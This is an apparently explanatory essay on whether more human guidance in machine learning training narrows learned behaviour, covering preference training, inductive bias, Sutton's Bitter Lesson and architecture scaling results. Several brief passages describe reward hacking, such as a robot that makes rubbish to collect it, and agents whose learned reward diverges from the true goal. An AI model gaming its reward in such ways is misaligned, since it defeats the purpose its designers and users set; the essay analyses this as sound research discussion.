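# Whether more human guidance in machine learning training makes learned behaviour narrower

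## What counts as human guidance in training, and what counts as narrower behaviour?

In machine learning, a program adjusts its internal numbers until it does well on examples or in trials, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. People still heavily influence the result by choosing the program's structure, collecting the material it learns from, deciding what counts as success, ruling out some actions and marking its work. All of these are forms of guidance, which means any information or restriction that people add to training. The narrowing claim is that more human guidance makes learned behaviour narrower and therefore less capable.

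The claim that more human guidance makes learned behaviour narrower is ambiguous, because guidance takes very different forms and a system can be narrow in one respect but broad in another.

### How training works

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters to improve a score called the training objective. For a model that labels photographs, the objective might be the number of wrong labels, which training would reduce.

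Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in stages. In the first, pretraining, a network with random parameters learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that this objective gives every token the same weight, whatever its quality. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not especially likely to answer a question. To address this, people collect instructions paired with good responses and fine-tune the model on these examples, training it to reproduce the responses. The mathematics barely changes from pretraining, but people have now chosen the text for a purpose.

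Reinforcement learning works by trial instead. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes an agent that observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Training shifts the agent's policy towards whatever earns the most reward over time. The policy is a rule, usually a trained network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is also a policy, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Where a computer can check the answer to a maths problem, the reward can be an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result.

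For many tasks nobody can write the reward down. What makes a summary good? Preference training gets round this by asking people which of two outputs they like better. In the common version a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. Written out, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

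where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $r$ the predicted human rating. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage. A large $\beta$ keeps the new policy close to the old one.

Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training. Developers also do most of their deliberate steering of a language model's behaviour at this stage, so if human guidance does narrow behaviour, it would do so in the stage where the field is now looking for gains.

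### Where people step in

von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, surveyed the ways in which engineers build existing knowledge into a learning system. They found four entry points: the training data, the set of functions the model could become, the learning algorithm, and a check on the finished model's output. Splitting these a little more finely, and adding the feedback that language models receive, gives seven.

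- Architecture. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, applies the same small filter across the whole picture, so a cat in the left corner and a cat in the right corner set off the same response.
- Data and examples. Engineers who want a self-driving car to cope with rain can add simulated street scenes in bad weather to the real footage.
- Rewards. A designer whose agent must fetch a key before it can reach its goal may pay it something for picking up the key.
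- Constraints. Deeper water in a lake is at least as dense as the water above it, and an engineer can penalise or throw out predictions that break the rule.
- Judgements of outputs. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons, in each of which a paid annotator had chosen the better of two summaries of a Reddit post.
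- Judgements of steps. A marker grades each line of a mathematical solution as well as its answer. This is process supervision: feedback on the intermediate steps of a solution or plan.
- Written principles. A developer writes down that the model should present both sides of a contested political question, and a second model grades responses against that sentence.

Every system trains with some human guidance, because people choose its pretraining text and its network. The claim that more guidance narrows behaviour therefore has to be a comparison between more guidance and less, and a fair test varies the guidance while holding the rest of the training fixed.

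### Hard and soft, correct and mistaken

Engineers can apply the lake rule in training as soft guidance, which makes some solutions less likely but can be overruled by evidence, or as hard guidance, which excludes solutions outright. For soft guidance, they add a term to the training objective that grows with each violation, multiplied by a weight they choose. The model can still make a prediction that breaks the rule if the measurements support it strongly enough. For hard guidance, they discard every prediction that breaks the rule, regardless of the measurements.

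Both are forms of inductive bias, which is anything that leads a learner to some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) treats many such biases as assumptions a person makes, independently of the data, about how the data arose or what a solution should look like. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) gives weight decay as a standard example of a soft bias, because it penalises large parameters and so steers training towards simpler functions without forbidding complicated ones.

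Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, has a small example that shows what is at stake. Suppose the task is to fit a curve through some points. A hard approach allows only second-order polynomials, which can bend once and no more. A soft approach allows terms up to $x^{15}$ but charges for them on a rising scale, by minimising

$$\text{misfit to the data}+\sum_j \gamma^{\,j} w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1$$

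where $w_j$ is the coefficient on $x^j$. If the points lie on a straight line, the cheapest good fit is a straight line. If they trace something complicated, the improvement in fit pays for the higher terms. Wilson compared the second-order polynomial, an unpenalised fifteenth-order one and the penalised fifteenth-order one on three problems with varying amounts of data. The penalised version was as good as or better than both of the others throughout.

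Whether the guidance is correct matters as much as whether it is strict. Wilson also reports experiments with networks that had either a strict or a soft built-in assumption of symmetry. The assumption is true of molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate. It did little harm there in either form, and the soft version often did as well as the strict one. Where the data had only an approximate symmetry, or none, the strict version fell well behind the soft one, so the mistaken assumption did harm mainly when the data could not override it.

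I doubt that more data can correct a mistaken reward as it can a mistaken penalty on curves. Devidze retells the textbook example of a robot that is rewarded for collecting rubbish and so learns to make more rubbish to collect. This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. Although the reward looks soft because it excludes no behaviour, nothing the robot experiences can overrule it, since training has no other measure of success. More training would make the robot better at producing rubbish to collect.

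The distinction between hard and soft is also less clear in practice. The policy that maximises the preference-training formula above multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, a result that Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) set out in slightly different notation in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. That factor is never zero, so formally no response disappears. But if the reference model uses two synonyms equally often and 55% of people favour one of them, training can nearly eliminate the other. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that this kind of training raises the odds of such a preference to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, odds of 55 to 45 become about 7.4 to 1, and the model picks the favoured word 88% of the time. With $\beta=0.01$, it picks that word practically always, which is almost the same effect as a rule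 against the other synonym.

Hard limits do not always matter. In a debate about language learning, the linguists Rawski and Heinz object that every learner works under some hard constraint, since the functions it can compute are fixed in advance. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies that these limits are so wide in large neural networks that the soft constraints within them do more to determine what the network learns. That seems right for today's language models, so an argument about guidance must consider soft constraints as well as what the guidance strictly forbids.

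### Three senses of narrower

Narrower behaviour can mean a smaller range of reachable behaviour, the set of policies that training could end in. Hard guidance shrinks this set by definition. Soft guidance may shrink it in effect, since some policies that training could reach in principle may be so far from its usual path that it never reaches them. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) supports counting such policies as unreachable. Its experiments use MAML, a method that searches for starting parameters from which a network learns new tasks quickly. They suggest that the solutions a learner can readily reach depend on how its parameters change during training and on the data it meets, as well as on built-in limits.

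Another is variety of output, or how much a trained system's responses to the same input differ. Researchers measure it by asking a model the same thing many times, commonly sixteen, and scoring how much the answers differ in wording or meaning. The last is range of competence, the span of tasks and situations in which a system performs well. People usually mean this when they call a system capable.

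Variety of output, range of competence and reachable behaviour can change separately, as in a translation system. Suppose a base model translates English into German. Its translations of "Can you send me the file?" are sometimes formal, sometimes informal and occasionally wrong. It can handle chat messages but translates contracts and medicine leaflets badly. Its developers then fine-tune it on careful formal translations from twenty fields. It now translates the sentence about the file formally every time, so variety has collapsed, but it also translates contracts and leaflets correctly, so its range of competence has grown. Whether its reachable behaviour has changed depends on what the developers did. Further training could bring back the informal pronoun if they only trained on formal examples, but not if they also deleted it from the vocabulary.

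Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a similar pattern when they followed Olmo 3, an open language model, through its post-training. Two of the resulting versions kept only 38% and 34% of the base model's variety of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, the version trained to reason at length went from 56% right at the first attempt to 93%. Given sixteen attempts, the base model and the trained ones all solved 94 to 97% of the problems. So the training had made an existing skill reliable, and part of the lost variety was variety among wrong answers. The size of that part depends on the task. Narrowing among correct answers made up only 38% of the lost variety on one programming test, but 83% on a test of following instructions.

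Variety can affect competence, though. A user who can easily check answers may ask a model for many and keep one that works, but near-copies add little to the chance of finding one. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a model in reinforcement learning eventually solved fewer of its own training questions than the base model did with the same number of samples. Concentrating on answers that worked for some questions had also made the model's attempts at unsolved questions more alike.

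### Three strengths of the claim

The universal version of the narrowing claim is that guidance always reduces capability. If "narrower" refers to reachable behaviour and the guidance is hard, the claim is true but uninteresting, because the excluded solutions may all have been bad. If it refers to range of competence, one counterexample is enough to refute the claim, such as two systems with the same data and computation where the one with more guidance does better over a broad set of tasks. Wilson's penalised polynomial, which beats or matches the unpenalised one on every problem, is already a small counterexample. A defender could fairly ask for one at the scale of a modern language model, and could add that a gain on the tasks people thought to measure may hide a loss elsewhere. Language model safety researchers call such a loss part of the alignment tax, which is the performance, money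 or time given up to make a system behave as intended.

The scaling form of the claim is more careful. It says that guidance helps when data and computation are scarce but reduces capability once they are plentiful. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* takes a similar view. Comparing systems at a single size can neither confirm nor refute this claim. Evidence against it would have to come from giving two systems more and more data and computation, and finding that the more guided one stays level or ahead up to the largest size. The penalised polynomial does stay level, but it has only sixteen coefficients, so it is weak evidence about networks with billions.

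The conditional form of the claim is that guidance reduces capability only when it is wrong or too rigid. This is a rival to the universal form, because it means that good guidance never reduces capability. It would be false if correct, soft guidance still left a system able to do less. But the claim can't be tested if anyone who sees a loss can declare afterwards that the guidance must have been wrong or too rigid. Its defenders need to define those terms before they look at the result.

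Dierking and colleagues come close to running this test. They fine-tuned three language models to favour one side of a disagreement over values, such as individual autonomy against the good of the group. The training used everyday dilemmas to which either side gives a reasonable answer. As intended, the models soon gave the trained side's answer to nearly every neutral question. They also lost much of their ability to take the other side when explicitly prompted to, mostly because they no longer recognised which answer belonged to it. This happened even though the guidance was soft and neither side's answers were false. A defender of the conditional form can reply that the training was too strong, and there is some support for this, since in the runs with a KL penalty, models trained with a weaker penalty lost more of the ability. The researchers then trained the models further, only on questions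 about which answer fits which view. Much of the lost ability returned and the models' default answers mostly stayed the same, so in this case more guidance widened what the models could do.

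## Why would human guidance limit what a system can learn?

The best-known reason to expect human guidance to limit a learning system comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation work best in the end, by a large margin. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers tend to prefer the less effective approach of teaching the machine what they know.

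His explanation starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case adding their own knowledge of the task is one of the few ways to do better. But if the price of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years, and a method that can use all of it may have overtaken one that can't.

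### Sutton's cases

Most computer chess researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game. The machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied instead on deep search, working through enormous numbers of possible continuations. Computer Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. Researchers had put great effort into using knowledge of the game to avoid search, and Sutton thinks this effort proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale. Go programs also played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how well the game will turn out from a given position.

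In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method for finding the most likely sequence of sounds or words behind a recording. The statistical methods won, using much more computation. In computer vision, researchers used to program systems to look for features they had designed by hand, such as edges or simple solid shapes. Deep networks later did much better without these hand-designed features.

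Sutton draws four observations from this history. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying. In the long run, though, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach of scaling up search and learning.

None of this was a controlled experiment. Sutton chose the cases himself, and his essay doesn't compare chess programs that differ only in how much human knowledge they contain. Vision is a mixed case because, by his own account, the winning networks kept convolution and a few other assumptions about images. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described the lesson as an empirical observation about one period of history and said it need not hold for the next 70 years.

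### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The computation available to researchers keeps growing by large factors.
2. Building human understanding of a task into a system improves it at today's level of computation.
3. That understanding is incomplete and partly wrong, because the world is more complicated than anyone's account of it.
4. Building it in also makes a method less able to use extra computation.
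5. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.
6. So, over a long enough period, systems with less built-in human understanding overtake systems with more.

Premises 3 and 4 describe different mechanisms that could operate independently. Sutton supports premise 3 by arguing that no simple account of space, objects or other minds can capture their complexity, so people should build in only the methods for discovering it. A program that can't depart from a simplified account can't do better than that account allows. But guidance limits a program in this way only if it is wrong and too rigid for evidence to overrule, whereas evidence can overrule Wilson's soft penalty on complicated curves. Premise 3 therefore supports only the conditional form of the narrowing claim.

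Premise 4 could apply even to knowledge that is entirely correct. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of FrameNet, PropBank and Abstract Meaning Representation, projects in which people marked up sentences by hand to show their meaning. According to the paper, formal representations of meaning were sound and allowed programs to draw valid inferences, but annotators are slow, expensive and inconsistent, and coverage grew only in proportion to their labour. A rule that someone writes down once doesn't have this problem, so this version of premise 4 mainly concerns guidance that people have to keep supplying.

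Sutton also has an explanation based on how researchers behave. Building in human knowledge takes time away from working on methods that scale, and people become attached to the approach they have invested in. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad but in practice always has been, and speculated that people get locked in. If this is the main cause, the remedy is for researchers to change their habits, and we can conclude little from those results about how guidance affects a learner.

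Premise 5 may hold only under certain conditions. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) contends that the bitter lesson applies where data are plentiful and conditions are stable. Where conditions shift and data are noisy, it argues, more computation mostly amplifies the noise, and simple methods that encode knowledge of the field do better. Chess and Go are very stable tasks because their rules don't change between training and play.

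### From built-in knowledge to human data

The 2019 essay is about knowledge that researchers put into their programs. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the worry to what systems learn from human data. They argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't go far beyond them, because new theorems and inventions aren't in the existing data. They also expect the supply of high-quality human data to run out.

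Silver and Sutton object most strongly to human judgements. In much of preference training, a rater decides whether an answer is good without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. They call this prejudgement, and say it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure consequences. An expert who marks a cake recipe on paper is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty provides a grounded reward. Both people give feedback, so Silver and Sutton are objecting to the timing and basis of the judgement, not to human involvement itself.

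This ceiling limits how well a system can perform, not the range of things it can do. Silver and Sutton's own account of the field's history is evidence against the claim that human guidance narrows behaviour. They say that earlier agents, which learned by trial and error in simulators, mastered games and other closed problems but never learned to handle open-ended, real-world ones. Training on human data then produced systems that could write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents. Although Silver and Sutton blame this training for the ceiling, they also credit it with an unprecedented breadth of behaviour.

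Nor do they propose to remove people from training. A user might ask for help with fitness, and a network would turn this goal into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then correct the reward. One way to write this is

$$\max_{\phi}\;U(\pi_\phi),\qquad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(o_t)\Big]$$

where $o_t$ stands for the measurements at time $t$, $r_\phi$ is the reward computed from them, $\pi_\phi$ is the policy that earns the most of it, and $U$ is the user's satisfaction with that policy. The agent does a great deal of learning on the right-hand side without human help. People supply $U$, which may take only a little data but determines what all the learning is for.

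### Did the human knowledge go away?

In *A Better Lesson* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that machine learning still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. People designed the convolutional networks that succeeded at labelling images, and they still had to find a suitable architecture and training routine for most new problems. Brooks gives the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, but the network had no reliable way to work out an object's real colour from the pixels. Engineers could build in a stage for handling colour or collect and label enough images for the network to learn it, and Brooks counts both as adding human knowledge.

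He seems right, since labels and architectures are guidance too. Sutton's cases therefore show that hand-written theories lost to other forms of guidance, not that systems with less guidance overall beat systems with more. Sutton could still answer that the form matters, because a larger network can learn more from the same labelled images, whereas a hand-built edge detector stays the same.

Brooks also disputed premise 1, writing that progress in chips was slowing and that only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks of the day. Those companies have kept increasing computation by spending more, so his argument has held up better as a point about who can afford the approach than as a prediction that it would stall.

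In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) questions whether language models support even a "soft" reading of Sutton's essay (the term is unrelated to soft guidance). On this reading, approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation. She also describes a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs, but doubts that many language researchers seriously hold it.

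The loophole Rogers finds is that Sutton wrote about the knowledge of the researchers who build the system, which leaves out the knowledge of everyone who wrote the text it trains on. A Go program can generate as many games as its computing power allows, and the rules always determine who won. Text has to come from people, and its quality varies with their reasons for writing it. A model can generate more text, but Rogers writes in her slides for the same work that this helps with form and not with content. Generated text can provide more examples of what a summary looks like, but the facts in the summaries still have to come from people.

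Rogers also points out that developers now choose training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks. She compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. She concludes that better models of human knowledge will always need better contributions from people. She limits this to areas where human knowledge is a large part of what the system models, so it applies less to formal mathematics, where a program can check a proof.

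Sutton told Patel that language models are clearly a way of using massive computation, but "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and conceded that they do better the more of it people put in. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them eventually, which would make language models another instance of the bitter lesson. So far, though, language models are evidence that a very large amount of human guidance, in the form of examples, can widen what a system does.

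Patel suggested that human text might be the starting point for learning from experience. AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's own examples, fits this quite well. The system, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning.

### How to do a task and what to aim at

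Sutton's evidence for the bitter lesson comes from tasks where both sides already agreed on what counted as success. The chess researchers and the builders of the search machine all wanted to win at chess, but they disagreed about how. A 2019 newsletter, Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, included the related point that the measure of success in vision and speech matches what people want, but may not when the goal is as vague as "solving intelligence".

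Sutton's own account of learning separates these two kinds of guidance. He told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary. For a chess player the reward is winning, and for a squirrel it might be getting nuts. The agent then learns for itself which steps lead to the reward. If taking a piece raises its estimate of its chance of winning, that increase reinforces the move. *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, a reader's notes on a reinforcement learning textbook, likewise recommends rewarding the agent with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and giving no reward for captures, because it may otherwise chase pieces and lose the game.

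Choosing a field for a system to work in is also guidance about aims. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the bitter lesson and forecasts that engineers will need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold. It argues that such a system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. That choice deliberately narrows what the system can do so that it performs better within that range.

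Suppose a hospital forbids its scheduling assistant to send patient records outside the building. The rule isn't a theory of how to schedule appointments, so a better scheduling method wouldn't show it to be mistaken. Extending Sutton's argument to rules like this, or to goals, requires further premises.

The argument that human guidance limits learning applies to goals only if a learner could discover a better goal than people can state, much as Go programs discovered better moves. *The Specification Trap* (2025) denies that it could, arguing that data about how people behave can't establish how anyone ought to behave. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes deciding what a system should aim at from the factual problem of finding out what people want and what an action would lead to. The bitter lesson could well apply to the factual problem, where a learned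 model of someone's wishes may beat a list that a programmer wrote. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) asks how many stated requirements a learner must see before it does well on related ones it hasn't seen. If a few are enough, less guidance would be needed, but people would still have to state some requirements.

The argument that prohibitions limit learning needs a different premise, that the forbidden acts are useful for the permitted work or that practising them builds skills the system needs elsewhere. If the assistant never has to send records anywhere to book an appointment, the hospital's rule doesn't hinder it. If it also arranges referrals to outside specialists, the rule may hinder it a good deal. The history of chess programs doesn't show which case is more typical.

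The annotation problem could carry over more directly if people have to judge every action an agent takes. Whether they judge aims or methods, more judgements would require proportionally more human labour, as more annotations did for FrameNet. Stating a goal only once avoids this, but *The Specification Trap* warns that a fixed specification becomes inadequate for autonomous systems as their abilities grow and the world changes. The paper therefore calls for specifications that stay open to revision, which means people have to keep supplying guidance.

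One can accept Sutton's view of methods and still think that choosing aims is a hard problem. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful future systems will be reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows how to make them follow human commands or care about human welfare.

In practice, one human judgement often contains guidance about both what to achieve and how to achieve it. A rater might give high marks to an assistant that asks a clarifying question because questions tend to lead to better answers. The assistant may then learn to ask questions for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses this confusion in a simple mathematical example, where people rate situations by what they expect to follow and a standard algorithm treats the ratings as the goal itself.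 The policy that scores best on the learned reward then does badly on the true reward, and even slight mixing of means and ends can cause severe misalignment. Silver and Sutton's objection to prejudgement applies to the rater's beliefs about what works, but the same rating also reflects the rater's view of what is worth wanting, and it may be too difficult to separate the two perfectly.

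## What do built-in assumptions cost as data and computation grow?

Network architecture is good for testing the narrowing claim because researchers can build an assumption into one network, leave it out of another, and train both with the same data and computation. By Sutton's argument, the network with the assumption should do better at first but fall behind as data and computation grow. Learning theory predicts this only if the assumption is at least slightly wrong, and experiments on images, molecules and proteins have given mixed results.

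### Why a learner needs some assumptions

Suppose a program must learn which mushrooms are edible from three yes-or-no features, such as whether the cap has spots, which together allow eight kinds of mushroom. Once the program has been given the correct labels for five kinds, there are still $2^3=8$ ways to label the other three, all consistent with those examples. Each unseen kind is edible in four of these labellings and poisonous in the other four. A program with no preference among labellings can therefore only guess, even if the five examples seem to follow an obvious rule. For this reason, Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner without any bias cannot generalise.

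David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 shows more generally that if every possible labelling is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on cases they haven't seen. A learner biased towards simple rules does well on labellings that follow simple rules, but its lower accuracy on the rest cancels out the gain.

The no free lunch theorem matches an assumption's gains on some tasks with equal losses on others, but it does so by giving every labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings are random. It therefore doesn't prove that more guidance makes learned behaviour narrower on the tasks people care about. One measure of randomness is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 strings of a given length have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself, because there are so few short programs.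 *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit them well. A preference for simple answers is enough for learning where the answers are simple, and it hurts on patternless tasks, which hardly ever come up in practice.

*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* describes experiments from 2024 in which every "impossible" variant of English that researchers tried was harder to learn than English itself. The researchers attributed the gap to inductive biases that match the structure of language. Some of those biases may be general and also help with many other tasks.

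The theorem proves that a learner needs some bias, but not that people have to supply a new one for each task, or that guidance that helps with one real task must harm performance on another.

### How a helpful restriction becomes harmful

Imagine collecting many separate samples of $n$ examples and fitting the same kind of model to each sample. For a new case $x$ with outcome $y$ and true average outcome $f(x)$, the expected squared error of the fitted model $\hat f$ is

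$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\big(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)]\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\hat f(x)]}_{\text{variance}}$$

No model can remove the noise. Bias here means the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction, a narrower meaning than in "inductive bias". Variance, or estimation error, is how much the prediction changes from one training sample to the next. A restricted model has less to estimate, so its variance is lower, but it may be unable to represent the truth. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) traces this view of built-in structure back at least to the computer scientist Jonathan Baxter, who treated an inductive bias as a restriction on the possible functions that improves the trade-off between bias and variance.

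Take a restricted model with 2 parameters and a squared bias of 0.02, and a flexible model with 10 parameters and no bias. Let the noise variance be 1. In ordinary linear regression, the estimation error is then roughly the number of parameters divided by $n$. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both, the errors are:

| Examples ($n$) | Restricted model ($0.02+2/n$) | Flexible model ($10/n$) |
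|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.0202 | 0.001 |

With 100 examples, the restriction cuts the error by more than half. With 10,000, the restricted model's error is about 20 times larger than the unrestricted model's, and more data will hardly help because the restricted model's error can never fall below 0.02. The two models have equal error when the reduction in estimation error equals the squared bias, at $n=(10-2)/0.02=400$. If the assumption were closer to the truth, with a squared bias of 0.002, this point would move to 4,000 examples. If the assumption were exactly true, the restricted model would have the lower error at every sample size, $2/n$ compared with $10/n$.

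In this example, the scaling form of the narrowing claim therefore holds for any assumption that is even slightly wrong, although the crossover may require more data than anyone will ever have. It fails for an assumption that is exactly right. The arithmetic also leaves out computation. It is based on the best fit, but training a real network may use up the available computation long before finding it.

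Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) argued in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* that a program limited to a fixed language may be unable to describe a new concept, and therefore unable to learn it. For example, a program that can only join features with "and" cannot learn the rule that mushrooms with spots or a ring are poisonous. They proposed a framework for extending the language automatically, using several sources of knowledge to recommend extensions. The original language would then restrict the program only until a new concept required an extension.

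### Assumptions that evidence can overrule

A soft assumption doesn't create a permanent floor like the 0.02 above. Suppose the task is to estimate a single unknown number from noisy measurements with variance 1. An expert guesses the number in advance, and expresses confidence in the guess as a normal distribution around it, called a prior, with variance $\tau^2$. The best estimate is then a weighted average:

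$$\text{estimate}=w\times\text{guess}+(1-w)\times\text{average measurement},\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+n\tau^2}$$

With $\tau^2=0.1$, the guess has a weight of 0.5 after 10 measurements and about 0.01 after 1,000. If the guess is 0 and the true value is 1, the estimate will be about 0.5 after 10 measurements and 0.99 after 1,000. Hard guidance is the case $\tau^2=0$, where the weight is 1 however large $n$ becomes, so the estimate stays at 0.

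With a prior variance of 0.0001, the guess still has a weight of 0.91 after 1,000 measurements, and it takes 10,000 to bring this down to a half. Someone with only 1,000 measurements would see little difference between this prior and a fixed rule. Whether guidance is soft in practice therefore depends on how strong it is relative to the evidence the learner will get.

When the guess is right, soft guidance gives a less accurate estimate than a hard assumption would, because the estimate still partly follows the noise in the measurements. This error also shrinks as measurements accumulate, while the error from a wrong hard assumption remains.

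Wilson generalises this argument to neural networks, which can have more parameters than training examples and still do well on new cases. He argues that long-standing theory explains this without treating such networks as a special case. One of the results he relies on is the countable hypothesis bound. Before seeing any data, give every possible function $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function satisfies

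$$\text{error on new cases}\;\le\;\text{error on training cases}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The bound depends on how much prior weight the learner gave to the function it ended up with, not on the number of parameters. For a complicated function with a prior weight of only $2^{-1000}$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about 0.19 with 10,000 examples and 0.019 with a million, so enough data makes even a very unlikely function safe to accept. A function with a weight of zero gets no guarantee, however much data there is. The same reasoning supports his penalised polynomial, which penalises complicated curves without ruling them out.

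### Convolution and attention

Every layer of a convolutional network is built on the assumptions that a pattern should be treated the same wherever it appears and that neighbouring pixels belong together. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed most of this built-in structure by using a transformer, the design behind today's language models. In a transformer, an operation called attention lets every part of the input draw directly on every other part. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares and processes them like the words of a sentence. When training starts, it has no information about which squares are next to each other, so it has to learn this from the data.

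"An Image is Worth 16x16 Words" compared vision transformers with ResNets, then the standard convolutional networks, on random subsets of 303 million labelled images. A small vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed when both had 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. A larger pair showed the same reversal. On the full collection, the vision transformers needed two to four times less computation to reach the same accuracy, averaged over five datasets. The paper concludes that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

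This looks like the crossover in the table above, and some evidence suggests why it happened. After training, the transformer's internal position codes were more alike for squares closer together and reflected the picture's rows and columns. Some of its attention in the early layers was also local, much as in a convolution. So with enough data, the network had learned part of what the convolutional design assumes. Networks that combined convolution with attention did slightly better at small computing budgets, but this advantage disappeared in larger models.

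Later work casts doubt on whether convolution held the ResNets back. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presents an updated convolutional network that competes well with leading vision transformers, using design choices that researchers had mostly studied before but never combined. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks at a much larger scale, on about 4 billion labelled images and with up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. Error kept falling steadily as training compute grew. The best network scored 90.4% on ImageNet, a standard test of image labelling. Other researchers' vision transformers had reached 90.2% with an estimated 120,000 core-hours and 90.45% with an estimated 280,000.

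The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Smith and colleagues compared their networks with published results from a slightly smaller image collection, estimated how much computing time those results would have taken on the same chips, and used a convolutional design that runs less well on other chips. They say their work reinforces the bitter lesson, because data and computation mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. But their results are also evidence against the scaling form of the narrowing claim, since the network with stronger built-in assumptions showed no sign of levelling off. This may be because the assumptions are very nearly true of photographs, and because a deep convolutional network can still combine distant parts of a picture after enough layers.

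The result may not hold for other kinds of image. *nnFoundation* (2026) describes training both designs on three-dimensional medical scans. Larger transformers did substantially better than smaller ones, but larger convolutional networks did not consistently improve on smaller ones, so the developers released a large transformer and a small convolutional network. They kept both because the designs had different strengths, depending on whether a task relied on local detail or on the whole scan.

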